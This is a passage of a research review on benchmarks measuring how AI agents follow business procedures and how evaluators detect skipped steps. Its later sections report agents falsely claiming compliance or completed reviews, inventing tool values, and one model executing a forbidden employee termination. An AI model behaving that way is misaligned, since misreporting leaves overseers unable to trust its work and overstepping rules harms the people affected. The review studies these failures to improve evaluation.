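SOP-Maze tests whether models choose the right branch of a procedure without using tools. Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese company Meituan, started from 300,000 records of language model use in the company's departments. They picked 23 common scenarios, such as taking restaurant reservations and rating customer service, and chose inputs that reflected the difficulties those departments had with models, so the benchmark is harder than the departments' typical work. The conference version (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) has 397 instances and 3,422 subtasks.

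Each prompt contains the procedure, an input such as a phone conversation, and a required output format. When the task is to reply to a customer, the model also has to give the number of the scripted reply it is using, so that a program can check the choice. The scenarios fall into two classes named after the shapes of plant roots:

- The 13 "lateral root" scenarios are wide. They have at most three levels, but a single decision can have more than ten options, and a procedure has about 58 endpoints on average.
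- The 10 "heart root" scenarios are deep, with long chains of steps in which each decision depends on the ones before it.

A completely correct answer gets 1 point, a wrong answer in the right format gets 0.2, and anything else gets 0. Wang and colleagues multiply the average by 100. If every answer is in the right format, a score of S means that the share of correct answers is

(S/100 − 0.2) / 0.8

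The best of the 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 with thinking, scored 46 overall, 64 on the deep scenarios and 32 on the wide ones. A model could score 20 for the format alone, and DeepSeek-V3.1 rarely got the format wrong, so its scores correspond to about 33%, 55% and 15% correct. No model scored above 20 in three of the wide scenarios. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

Requiring the whole answer to match makes the scores lower than the accuracy on individual decisions. Each instance has 8.6 subtasks on average, so if errors were independent, a model that got 88% of subtasks right would get about a third of instances completely right.

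The deep and wide scenarios also involve different tasks, so the gap between 64 and 32 doesn't prove that wide procedures are harder to follow. Most of the deep scenarios are sales or booking conversations, while the wide ones include extracting details, classifying complaints and calculating schedules. A fair comparison would vary the shape of the procedure and keep the task the same.

Amazon's SOP-Bench comes closer to this. Its expanded version, *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026), has 2,411 tasks in 12 business domains, with procedures that human experts drafted and a language model refined. It includes an easy and a hard procedure for detecting abuse of a referral scheme. The easy one has three tools and three possible outcomes, and the hard one has six tools and seven outcomes. Claude 4 Opus did about equally well on both:

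| Type of agent | Easy procedure | Hard procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Function-calling (the model requests tools directly) | 95% | 98% |
| ReAct (the model writes its reasoning between tool calls) | 97% | 96% |

The hard procedure took 34% to 51% longer. So more branches don't necessarily lead to more errors, at least when the conditions are clear and the model has time to work through them.

Models averaged 28% success on a procedure for annotating video, which has only two decision points, compared with 84% on the hard referral procedure, which has 12. The video procedure is the longest in the benchmark, at 4,492 tokens, and comes with 26 tools, 20 of them irrelevant. Removing the irrelevant tools raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate from 20.8% to 37%, so choosing among similar tools was part of the problem, but most attempts still failed.

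The original SOP-Bench had 1,811 tasks in 10 domains, on which function-calling agents averaged 27% and ReAct agents 48%. In the 2026 version, the best combination, Claude 4 Opus with ReAct, averaged 72.4%. The models and the set of procedures both changed, so the rise does not measure progress on a fixed test. The best result on each procedure ranged from 100% for patient intake to 58% for checking the identity of business customers. Nandi and colleagues emphasise that Claude 4 Opus beat the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, which averaged 63.3% with ReAct. But Opus and Sonnet are different lines of model, and a closer comparison is with Claude Opus 4.5, which averaged 68.3%. That four-point gap is weak evidence that the newer model is worse, since results vary so much between procedures, and all three models are now out of date.

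### When the correct branch is a refusal

Many conditions in an SOP determine whether the agent may act at all. Li and colleagues test this by writing each rule twice, as prose for the agent and as code for the evaluator. They then generate cases in which different combinations of the conditions are true. In some cases the agent should carry out the customer's request, and in others it should refuse. A run passes only if it meets three requirements:

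- The agent never took an action whose conditions were false.
- The final database matches the one that the coded version of the procedure would produce.
- The agent made the required checks before each action, so it cannot pass by guessing that a condition holds.

The current version of *SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has more than 900 tests in seven domains, and many strong models of the time passed only 30% to 50%. The first version had 663 tasks in five domains, of which GPT-4o passed 69.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 49.2%. When Li and colleagues removed the tools and rules that were irrelevant to the request, the scores rose to 78.7% and 73.3%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could therefore apply many of the rules but had trouble finding the relevant ones.

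Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Compile, Then Page*, ran the benchmark on newer models. These are the results on 125 bank tasks with the original procedure text in the prompt:

| Model | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 81.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8% |

Nine tasks were left out, none of which any model on the official leaderboard had passed, in some cases because of faults in the simulated bank. The last two models in the table are old and are included for comparison. None of the six is among the strongest models of late 2026, so the table doesn't show how well the best models follow these rules.

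Scores from different papers are hard to compare even for the same model. Qwen2.5-7B passed about 5% of the bank tasks on the official leaderboard and 65.6% here. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to the software that runs the conversation and the tool calls.

Of the 125 tasks, 86 require a refusal. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 68.6% of these and 74.4% of the tasks in which it should act. Yu and colleagues then rewrote the procedure so that each condition appeared next to the tool that tests it and the consequence of failing it. With the rewritten procedure in its prompt, the model passed 93.0% of the refusal tasks, while its score on the others fell slightly, to 71.8%.

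The rewrite had more information as well as a clearer structure. To separate the effects of the two, Yu and colleagues added instructions for testing each condition to the original text. This raised the overall score from 70.4% to 76.8%, a difference that could be chance, whereas the full rewrite raised it to 86.4%. A version of the rewrite in ordinary prose scored 88.0%, so the benefit did not depend on making the procedure look like a program. Qwen3.7-Plus scored 85.6% with or without the rewrite. Some failures to follow a procedure are therefore due to how it is written, and stronger models may have fewer of these failures.

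### Evaluating the condition and acting on it

An agent can take the wrong branch because it misjudges the condition or because it acts wrongly on a condition it judged correctly. Wang and colleagues sorted the errors in SOP-Maze into three types: "route blindness" (taking the wrong branch or skipping ahead), "conversational fragility" (misunderstanding the customer) and calculation errors. Claude Opus 4 with thinking gave 227 answers that were wrong but in the right format. Of these, 151 involved route blindness, 149 conversational fragility and 60 calculation errors, with some answers counted more than once.

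In most of the conversational errors, models misjudge the condition for a branch. One customer threatens to complain but ends with "I'll let it slide this time", and models still record a complaint. Another is driving, and the transcript mixes the car's navigation instructions with the customer's replies. Models treat all of it as navigation and miss the "yes" that the next step depends on. Ghazarian, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), whose *TOD-ProcBench* tests procedures in multi-turn customer dialogue, criticise earlier dialogue benchmarks for oversimplifying instructions. SOP-Maze suggests that tidy customer messages are an equally serious simplification.

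To find the causes, Wang and colleagues took one scenario for each type of error and made it easier in stages. They began by asking only about the relevant rule, with the whole procedure still in the prompt. They then removed the irrelevant parts of the procedure, and finally removed the procedure altogether and asked a direct question. They ran this on the three best models:

| Type of error | Scenario | Result |
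|---|---|---|
| Route blindness | Clarifying a bulk order | A sharp rise when the question covered only one rule, then little change |
| Conversational fragility | Detecting sarcasm in a sales call | Small gains, levelling off at about 70% |
| Calculation | Measuring how long an agent took to reply | A steady rise to 90% |

In the bulk-order scenario, the models improved with all the irrelevant text still there, so prompt length was not the main problem. They could apply each rule but had trouble applying many at once. In the sales call, they failed to recognise sarcasm even when asked about it directly, so a clearer procedure would not have helped much. In the reply-time scenario, they could do the subtraction but did it badly while following the rest of the procedure. Sinha and colleagues saw a similar pattern with running sums.

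Each result comes from a single scenario, so the causes may differ in other scenarios. The reply-time figures also use a different measure from the main results. Claude Opus 4 started at 40% accuracy in the reply-time experiment, but its main score for the same scenario was 20 out of 100, which is too low for 40% of its answers to be completely correct. The reply-time experiment may have given credit for partly correct answers.

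Tests with tools can expose errors that can't occur in SOP-Maze. Li and colleagues found that agents most often failed by not carrying out the required checks properly. Wrong decisions about whether an action was allowed were less common. An agent that skips a check has failed to evaluate the condition rather than misjudged it.

An agent can also choose the right step but carry it out wrongly. In a JourneyBench loan conversation, the customer gave a credit score of 720, but GPT-4o used 700, the example value in the tool's description. The error didn't affect the next branch because Balaji and colleagues had fixed the tool's reply in advance. With a real tool that had a cut-off of 720, the same error would have led to the wrong branch.

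Knowing the current step doesn't guarantee the right action either. When Yu and colleagues asked four models to reconstruct their position in the procedure, all four scored between 0.91 and 0.99, including GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, the two weakest on the bank tasks. This fits the outage conversation, where the agent had reported the failed verification before GPT-4o ignored it.

Balaji and colleagues also ran JourneyBench with software that evaluated the conditions and gave the model only the current node and its tools. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.511 to 0.857 when a tool failed, but stayed at 0.87 when everything worked. The model could evidently make the calls but had trouble deciding when to stop. But the software also removed the tools the model would have needed to take the wrong branch, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the model misjudged conditions or ignored them.

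### What each score can detect

The outage conversation's score would depend on the scoring method. An evaluator who looked only at the final answer might pass it, because the customer got the information. The customer-service benchmark τ-bench relies mainly on comparing databases, which would miss the violation because looking up an outage changes no records. An evaluator would have to examine the tool calls to find it.

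| Benchmark | What the evaluator scores | What the score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| SOP-Maze | One structured answer | Skipped reasoning behind a correct answer, and all errors in using tools |
| SOP-Bench | The final output | Skipped checks and forbidden calls, if the output is right |
| SOPBench | Rule violations, the final database and the checks before each action | False or misleading statements to the customer |
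| JourneyBench | The exact sequence of tool calls, and their arguments | False or misleading statements to the customer |

Like Mohammadi's fixed-order rule, JourneyBench's score can be too strict. It gives a harmless extra lookup the same zero as an unauthorised loan approval. SOPBench, which is more flexible, requires the checks to come before the action but accepts any order the procedure allows.

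A score based on the final output does little to explain a failure. On SOP-Bench's aircraft inspection procedure, Claude 4 Opus succeeded in 97% of tasks as a ReAct agent and 45% as a function-calling agent with the same tools. Writing out its reasoning may have helped the ReAct agent choose the right branches, but it could also take up to 15 rounds, compared with 10 for the function-calling agent, and had to use at least one tool before answering. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing the traces to find the step where the function-calling agent first went wrong.

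## Skipped steps and false reports of compliance

In the support protocol, the second complaint requires an identity check. An agent can get this step wrong in four ways, and an evaluator needs a different record to detect each one:

| Failure | Example | Record needed |
|---|---|---|
| Step omitted | The agent never queries the customer database. | A complete log of tool calls, and a list of the steps the protocol required |
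| Result ignored | The database reports a mismatch, and the agent discusses the account anyway. | The tool's results, and what the agent did next |
| Step too late | The agent reads out the bill and then checks identity. | The order of calls and messages |
| Step claimed but never done | The agent writes "I've verified your identity" without querying the database. | The agent's messages alongside the log |

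A run can contain more than one of these. An agent that claims a check it never made has also omitted the check.

The log has to contain more than the names of the tools. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) tested rules for detecting whether agents that extract values from datasheets had used navigation and cross-checking tools. The rules caught agents that had no access to those tools, but an agent that used the right tool on the wrong document would pass. The log also has to cover subagents, to which an agent can delegate part of a task, since one of them may have made the check.

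An agent can run a check too late or too early. In MANTRA's premature writes, an agent changed something before looking anything up, so any later lookup came too late to inform the change. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, includes a check that came too early. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. Detecting this requires a record of the file's versions as well as the order of the calls.

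### Skipped tools and ignored results

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) separates omitted steps from ignored results. The benchmark has 750 tasks that require a tool and 250 that don't, in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and property. When a task requires a tool, the tool returns a value that differs from what a model might plausibly remember, such as an unexpected share price, so answers from memory can be detected. A rule-based classifier and two judge models label each response, and the benchmark uses the majority label.

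These are the results for five of the 19 models on the tasks that required a tool:

| Model | Used the tool correctly | Skipped the tool | Ignored the result | Added invented data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% |

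Skipping the tool was the most common failure for every model except Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 70B skipped it on 24% of the tasks that needed one, even though it called a tool on 78% of the tasks that didn't, so a general reluctance to use tools doesn't fully explain the skipping.

Each task consists of a single request, so the benchmark can't measure late steps or steps forgotten during a long procedure. It also has no separate label for a step claimed but never done. glm-4-9b made no tool calls, but some of its answers began with "Per" and the name of a tool, followed by plausible values. Soni counted these as skipped tools and left the model out of the main ranking. The label is correct but omits the more serious problem, which is that a reader would think the values came from the tool.

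### Claiming that something does not exist

An agent that reports finding nothing is also making a claim about its work, since the claim is worth little if the agent didn't look in the right places. Flynt (2026), in *GroundEval*, tests this with questions about a simulated company's messages, tickets and documents. The score for a question combines the answer with the path the agent took to it:

score = (w₁ × answer + w₂ × path) × (1 − v)²

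Here v is the rate at which the agent's tool calls broke rules about access or dates. For questions about whether something exists, w₁ is 0.3 and w₂ is 0.7, so most of the credit is for searching properly.

In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to determine whether anyone had created a certain kind of page on a given date. It answered that the page did not exist, but it had never fetched the page that would have proved it wrong. It scored 0 for the answer and 0.273 for the path, for a total of 0.191. Flynt gave the question and the agent's reply to two judge models. Kimi K2.6 scored the reply 0.9 and praised the agent for checking "all Confluence activity on that date", and ChatGPT-5.5 scored it 0.85.

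The judges saw neither the log nor the correct answer, so the case doesn't show that a judge with the log would have failed too. In Mohammadi's experiment, a judge that could read every step did much better than one that saw only the reply. Flynt's evidence is also limited to one model and 96 questions. On the 39 questions about existence, the model's average answer score was 0.359 with search tools and 0.487 with no tools. The difference could be chance, but it isn't evidence that the searches helped.

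### HANDBOOK.md

The most detailed evidence on skipped and ignored checks in office work comes from *HANDBOOK.md* by Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026). They work at Surge AI, which produces data for training and testing models. Their benchmark has 65 tasks set in ten fictional companies, covering finance, human resources, insurance, logistics and medical billing. Each task gives the agent a handbook of 20 to 124 pages, along with files and simulated email, chat and calendar services. The requests are short and ordinary, such as handling the day's unread emails according to the handbook.

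Experts wrote ten base handbooks, and each task uses a version of one of them with changed rules. A lab result might be valid for six months in one version and twelve in another. A model therefore can't succeed by remembering a handbook from another task.

A total of 824 programmed criteria check the final state of the files and services. Of these, 592 check that the agent did something required and 232 check that it didn't do something forbidden. In one task, the agent has to schedule exit interviews for three departing employees in a calendar that already contains 283 events. Three criteria check the date and time of each interview. Another requires the calendar to contain exactly 286 events at the end, so an agent that schedules a fourth interview fails.

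Panavas and colleagues tested 20 models, half of them at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 30 configurations. Each configuration attempted every task four times, with an average of about 30 tool calls per attempt. An attempt passed only if it met every criterion.

In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 at its highest effort did best, passing 36.2% of attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol was the best model from another company, at 23.5%. On Surge AI's *Benchmarks* page in late 2026, Gemini 4 Neon, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 share first place at 52.3%. Even the best models still fail nearly half of the attempts, though a task has almost 13 criteria on average and missing one fails the attempt. If errors were independent, a score of 52.3% would mean that a model met about 95% of the criteria.

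For the models in the original June release, Panavas and colleagues also calculated how many attempts would pass if one failed criterion were allowed:

| Model | No failed criteria | At most one failed criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (highest effort) | 21.9% | About 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (default) | 18.9% | About 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.5% | About 32% |

Allowing one missed criterion roughly doubled the scores of the leading models, though GPT-5.5's score rose by only half. Opus 4.8 at its highest effort and GPT-5.5 score about the same under strict grading, but about 31% of Opus's failed attempts missed a single criterion, compared with about 13% of GPT-5.5's. Panavas and colleagues argue that the missed criterion is often an important control, such as an approval, and that tolerating the miss would defeat the purpose of the handbook. They don't report how often it was an important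 control rather than something much less serious, such as an incorrect subject line.

### More reasoning had an uneven effect

Of the ten models that ran at two levels of effort, seven scored higher at the higher level, two scored the same and one scored lower. These are five of them:

| Model | Lower effort | Higher effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 34.2% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.9% | 21.9% |
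| GPT-5.5 | 21.5% | 21.5% |
| GLM 5.2 | 12.7% | 10.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.7% | 10.4% |

Panavas and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning helps when a model has failed to draw a conclusion, but not when it has failed to read something. The scores don't test this explanation. They are also too noisy to support many conclusions about individual models. Each configuration made 260 attempts, so even the three-point gain for Opus 4.8 is a difference of only eight attempts. Together, the ten comparisons suggest a small average benefit from extra reasoning.

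### Four patterns of failure

Panavas and colleagues read the traces of failed attempts and describe four patterns. They don't report how many traces they read or how often each pattern occurred, so the cases below show what can happen but not how common it is. The models in these cases are also older than those now at the top of the ranking.

Agents sometimes follow a request in their inbox even when the handbook forbids it. In one test, a human resources handbook prohibited starting an involuntary termination without written authorisation from the HR director or the employee relations specialist. The inbox contained an email from a vice president, who held neither post, ordering the immediate termination of an employee. GPT-5.5 carried out the order in all three attempts that Panavas and colleagues examined. It filed the ticket, requested final pay, had the employee's access revoked and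 announced the departure in the company chat. In one attempt, it searched for the written authorisation, found none and still went ahead. Because the forbidden action was the same in all three attempts, an evaluator would need the log to know whether the agent had looked for authorisation.

An agent may also make a check and then act against the result. In one case, a finance handbook required a manager's approval for any item over $5,000, but the approval for a $7,500 expense came from the junior analyst who had incurred it. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged the item, found the approval message and looked up five users to find out who had posted it. It then confused the analyst with the finance controller in its reasoning, cleared the expense and told the controller that every large item had a documented approval.

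Opus 4.8 misremembered the result and acted on that version, so "ignored" is not quite the right word. Surge AI also uses this case in its account of the benchmark as an example of details getting lost over a long task. A rule that checked only for the user lookups would pass the run, since the agent made all of them.

The agent can also skip a check and act as if it had succeeded. A pharmacy's handbook required lab results from the previous six months and prohibited submitting a request to the insurer with older ones. The patient's result was dated 29 September 2025, and the task took place on 30 March 2026, so the result was one day too old. Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted the request without opening the file. The file's name included the date, so the agent didn't strictly need to open it, but it didn't act on the date in the name either.

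The last pattern is a false claim of compliance in the agent's final report. After submitting the expired lab result, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote that it had processed the case "strictly according to the Standard Operating Procedure". Panavas and colleagues report that nearly every failed attempt ended with a confident statement of this kind, often citing the sections that the agent had violated.

The criteria check the files and services rather than the agent's account of its work, so they would not have caught this false report by themselves. If the lab result had been a few days newer, the agent could have submitted it unopened, claimed strict compliance and passed. This would be a corrupt success, in which the agent gets the right result after breaking the procedure. The pass rate therefore does not measure how often the agent made every required check.

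### How often agents claim work they have not done

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, counted false claims directly. They asked agents to review files, for example to audit the security of a billing service, and to report how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted in the models' context windows. A program then searched the agent's log, including the logs of subagents, to see which files the agent had read. The test was lenient, since a file counted as read if the log contained even one line found only in that file.

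The 12 models missed at least one file in 68% of 1,140 runs. A judge model then sorted the reports on these incomplete reviews into three groups:

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 5% | 37% | 58% |
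| Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| All 12 models | 774 of 1,140 | 20% | 28% | 53% |

In most of its incomplete reviews, Grok 4.6 skipped work without reporting it, and it disclosed the omission about as often as Claude Fable 5 did. Counting only explicit false claims would therefore make Grok 4.6 look unusually honest. Evaluations should count and report silent omissions and false claims separately.

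Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed them at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that read every file. Reviewing files is simpler than following a multi-state protocol, because every file is a required step and the order doesn't matter. There is no obvious reason to expect agents to report more accurately on a harder procedure.

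False reports are also common outside tests. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the logs and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of the reports. The paper counts a claim as unfaithful if the log contradicts it or doesn't support it, so some of these claims may have been true.

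Many such claims concern results rather than steps. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had retracted or corrected after a user objected, 69% overstated the success of the task. One agent changed a database program and reported that the necessary tables would now exist. It had made the change, but the program discarded every instruction for creating a table, and the user got the same errors as before. Claims about steps are easier to check. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes an agent that reported "All tests pass" when it had searched the text of the test files but never run a test.

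Models' admissions of failure seem to be much more reliable than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE*, all nine unsupported final reports were claims of completion, while none of the 21 reports of partial work or failure conflicted with the logs. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an evaluator with limited time should check the claims of success.

AI companies now track this behaviour themselves. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models, which describe each model's tests and risks, include scores for "false completion claims". In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on claims from subagents without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours OpenAI found in coding work.

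### Innocent explanations

An agent may skip a step because it appears redundant, such as asking for an account number that the customer gave a minute ago. Something similar could explain some of the skipped steps in ToolFailBench, where the model may have had a plausible value in memory. This doesn't justify skipping the step, because many checks exist to catch cases where the expected answer is wrong. It also doesn't explain why an agent would claim to have made the check, though a false report doesn't require an intention to deceive.

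The agent may also never have read the rule. Panavas and colleagues found that failing agents usually located the handbook and quoted from it, but an agent can quote one section without having read another. For each planted defect, Smyth and colleagues list every line needed to identify it and check whether all of those lines appeared in the agent's tool results. An evaluator could do the same with the lines that make up a rule. If the lines never reached the model, the agent failed to read the rule rather than to follow it.

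Rules can also conflict with requests. In the termination case, the user's instruction to follow the handbook should have settled the matter, but the user also told the agent to complete any actions due "within X days" immediately instead of deferring them, which may have encouraged GPT-5.5 to act. Sometimes an email should override the handbook. In the exit-interview task, the handbook's author had sent amendments by email, and the user explicitly gave these priority. The agent therefore has to work out who has the authority to change a rule. An evaluator could test this by running the termination task twice, with the order coming from the vice president in one version and from the HR director in the other. An agent that understands the rule would refuse the vice president's order and carry out the HR director's.

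Sometimes a tool failure causes a false report. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools, traced many failures to services that returned only part of the data without warning. The log would then show a completed step, and the agent would wrongly report success because it had no sign that data was missing. The audit found only four cases in which agents declared false success, but it was too small to establish a rate.

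*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, on calls to tools that never returned a usable value. When the tool reported an error, the model never invented a value or gave a false reason for not having one. But when the tool reported success and replaced the value with "[REDACTED]", the model did one or the other in 45% of cases, often by presenting the placeholder as the answer.

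The prompt didn't cover failed calls, and neither did any of the nine popular agent frameworks that Sethi and colleagues examined. When they added an instruction to begin each answer with a line stating whether the retrieval had succeeded, the share of dishonest answers across all types of failure fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. Every call in the experiment failed, so the result doesn't show how often the model would report a failure when the tool had worked. The support protocol has the same gap as the original prompt, since it requires an identity check but doesn't specify what to do if the database returns nothing. Adding an instruction for that case would give the agent an alternative to skipping the check or pretending that it succeeded.

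## Loss of compliance over long conversations

A support agent may check a customer's identity when the second complaint arrives on turn 3 but skip the check when it arrives on turn 40. This drift is hard to explain because several things increase together. A longer conversation has more turns, more tokens, and usually more content that competes with the instruction, such as requests to skip the formalities. The model's own mistakes can also accumulate, and this lowered accuracy in the running-sum experiments.

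### Varying one kind of length at a time

An evaluator can separate these causes by changing what happens between the first and second complaints. If the prompt specifies that calm turns in normal service don't clear the first complaint, the second one requires an identity check however much calm conversation comes between them. Four versions would be enough:

| Version | Customer messages in between | Tokens in between | Requests to skip formalities |
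|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4 | 2,000 | 0 |
| More turns | 40 | 2,000 | 0 |
| More tokens | 4 | 20,000 | 0 |
| More competing content | 4 | 2,000 | 4 |

The token counts include the agent's replies, which the evaluator would write in advance so that every model sees the same text. The separation between number of exchanges and token count isn't perfect, because forty exchanges in 2,000 tokens have to be very short, and four in 20,000 tokens have to contain something like a pasted document.

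Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested how a model's earlier replies affect its final answer. They took finished conversations in which a user had revealed a task piece by piece, and replayed the user's messages with each of the model's earlier replies replaced by the word "Acknowledged". On a subset of 264 conversations, this raised the final answer's score by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they repeated the word to match the length of each original reply, the gain was 0.068, so almost all of the gain came from removing the replies' content rather than from shortening the conversation. Across all 2,973 conversations, the gain was only 0.027.

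*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varied the competing content in tests of eight models on 414 multi-turn tasks. Average accuracy was 55.4%. It fell to 51.0% when two messages were added in which the user only asked for clarification, and to 47.4% when the user instead proposed a change in the first message and rejected it in the second. The first drop could come from the extra turns or tokens, but the further drop to 47.4% comes mainly from the content, since the number of messages is the same. *IHDec* (2026) found that models followed system instructions least well in multi-turn conversations where the user contradicted those instructions twice.

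### Instruction drift within eight rounds

Research on drift often starts from *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as an instruction to reply in French. To test a round, they went back to it, replaced the other chatbot's message with a fixed question, and scored the new answer with a short program. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own system prompt less and less as the rounds went on, and gradually adopted the other chatbot's instruction. GPT-3.5 also drifted.

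Turns, tokens and competing content all increased in this experiment. Li and colleagues suggested that the cause was attention decay. When a transformer generates a token, each of its attention heads spreads weights that add up to 1 over the text so far. The share that goes to the system prompt is

π(t) = Σᵢ αₜ,ᵢ

where αₜ,ᵢ is the weight on token i at step t, and the sum covers the tokens of the system prompt. In the attention head they plotted, π stayed almost constant within a reply and dropped sharply between turns. If the head had spread its attention evenly, π would have fallen smoothly with every new token, regardless of turns.

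They acknowledge that this shows only that attention decay and drift occur together. The attention data also come from a 7-billion-parameter model, while the main drift results come from one ten times as large. To reduce drift, they changed the model's calculation to raise the system prompt's share of attention from π to π^k, with k between 0 and 1. If k is 0.5, for example, a share of 4% becomes 20%. For the same loss of accuracy on a knowledge test, this worked at least as well as repeating the system prompt before the user's messages, although repetition did better late in the conversation. Neither result confirms that attention decay causes drift, because drawing attention to an instruction could improve compliance whatever caused the drift.

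Later studies suggest other mechanisms. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Lu and colleagues found that models move along an "Assistant Axis" in their internal activity during long conversations. The models move most when the user is vulnerable or the discussion turns to the conversation itself.

Models can also break a rule that they can repeat. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models research briefs with fixed constraints, such as a budget, and had them revise a proposal over six turns. In one condition the user wrote only "Continue." and in another asked for more novelty, a stronger design and extra components. These requests lowered adherence by about a third of a point on a four-point scale compared with "Continue.", and controlling for the length of the final proposal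 barely changed the difference.

After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model to restate the constraints in a separate copy of the conversation. After he corrected for cut-off answers, every run under pressure passed this test. Yet the share of final proposals that departed from at least one constraint ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. These shares depend heavily on the judge, and GPT-5.4 as judge found more departures for every model than Claude Opus 4.6 did. About 91% of the departures Claude Opus 4.6 found stretched a constraint rather than clearly violating it. Human raters found clear violations in 36.6% of the proposals written under pressure and 7.7% of those written in a single turn.

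These models still had access to the rule, since the brief was in the context window and the longest conversation filled only 6.3% of that window. Attention decay is still possible, though. A model might attend to the brief enough when someone asks about it but too little while writing a proposal.

### Fifty turns with realistic constraints

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, tested much longer conversations. They extracted 1,446 constraints from real chats, such as "Don't use any pronouns", and had simulated users ask 50 everyday questions in a row. A turn counts as successful if the reply satisfies every constraint in force at that point. There are five regimes, which differ in how the user introduces the constraints:

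| Regime | Constraints | Average change from turn 1 to turn 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Single | One, from the first turn | −26.1 points |
| Tuples | Three, from the first turn | −37.5 points |
| Replace | A new one replaces the old one every 10 turns | −22.7 points |
| Add | One at first, a second on turn 11 and a third on turn 21 | −65.4 points |
| Everything | The user adds or replaces up to three at arbitrary points | −27.2 points |

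(Replace and Add also have versions with changes every five turns.)

The paper describes the last result, the mean difference in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 50 across 11 models, as an average performance drop of 27%, but the figure is in percentage points. A fall from 90% to 63%, for example, is 27 points but a relative loss of 30%. Each regime has 200 conversations, so one conversation changes accuracy by half a point. All 11 differences in this regime are multiples of 0.5, which would be unlikely if they were relative changes. The abstract's "more than 9%" is the smallest drop, for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The largest was 48 points, for Gemma3-4B.

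Part of the drop in the Add regime occurs because the model has more constraints to satisfy as the conversation goes on. If a model satisfied each constraint 90% of the time, independently of the others, its accuracy would fall from 90% with one constraint to 73% with three, even without drift. The Everything regime may have the same problem, since constraints can accumulate there too. The 26-point drop in the Single regime is a cleaner measure of drift because the requirement is the same on every turn.

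In the Replace regime, accuracy returned to its first-turn level whenever the user replaced the constraint, even on turn 41, so a long conversation doesn't by itself stop a model from following a new instruction. But by turn 50, nine turns after the last replacement, average accuracy was 22.7 points below its starting level, almost as large a drop as in the Single regime over the whole conversation. The old constraints were still in the text and may have interfered with the new one. This would fit Chen and colleagues' finding that new errors often contained requirements the user had rejected or replaced.

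Token counts don't explain the differences between models very well. In the Single regime, Gemma3-4B's conversations averaged 27,000 tokens and its accuracy fell by 54.5 points, while Qwen3-4B's averaged 42,000 tokens and its accuracy fell by 12.5. Some conversations exceeded the context window, and the test software then dropped the oldest text. In the Single regime, this could have deleted the constraint, particularly for GPT-oss-120B, whose conversations averaged 95,000 tokens. The dropped text can't explain the decline in the Everything regime, where the user had stated every active constraint within the previous 15 turns.

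A judge model graded each reply separately. In a validation test, it correctly classified 88.3% of the compliant answers and 98.8% of the violations, so its errors would lower measured accuracy throughout a conversation but would not make it decline as the conversation went on. None of the 11 models tested is among the strongest of late 2026.

### The case for an equilibrium

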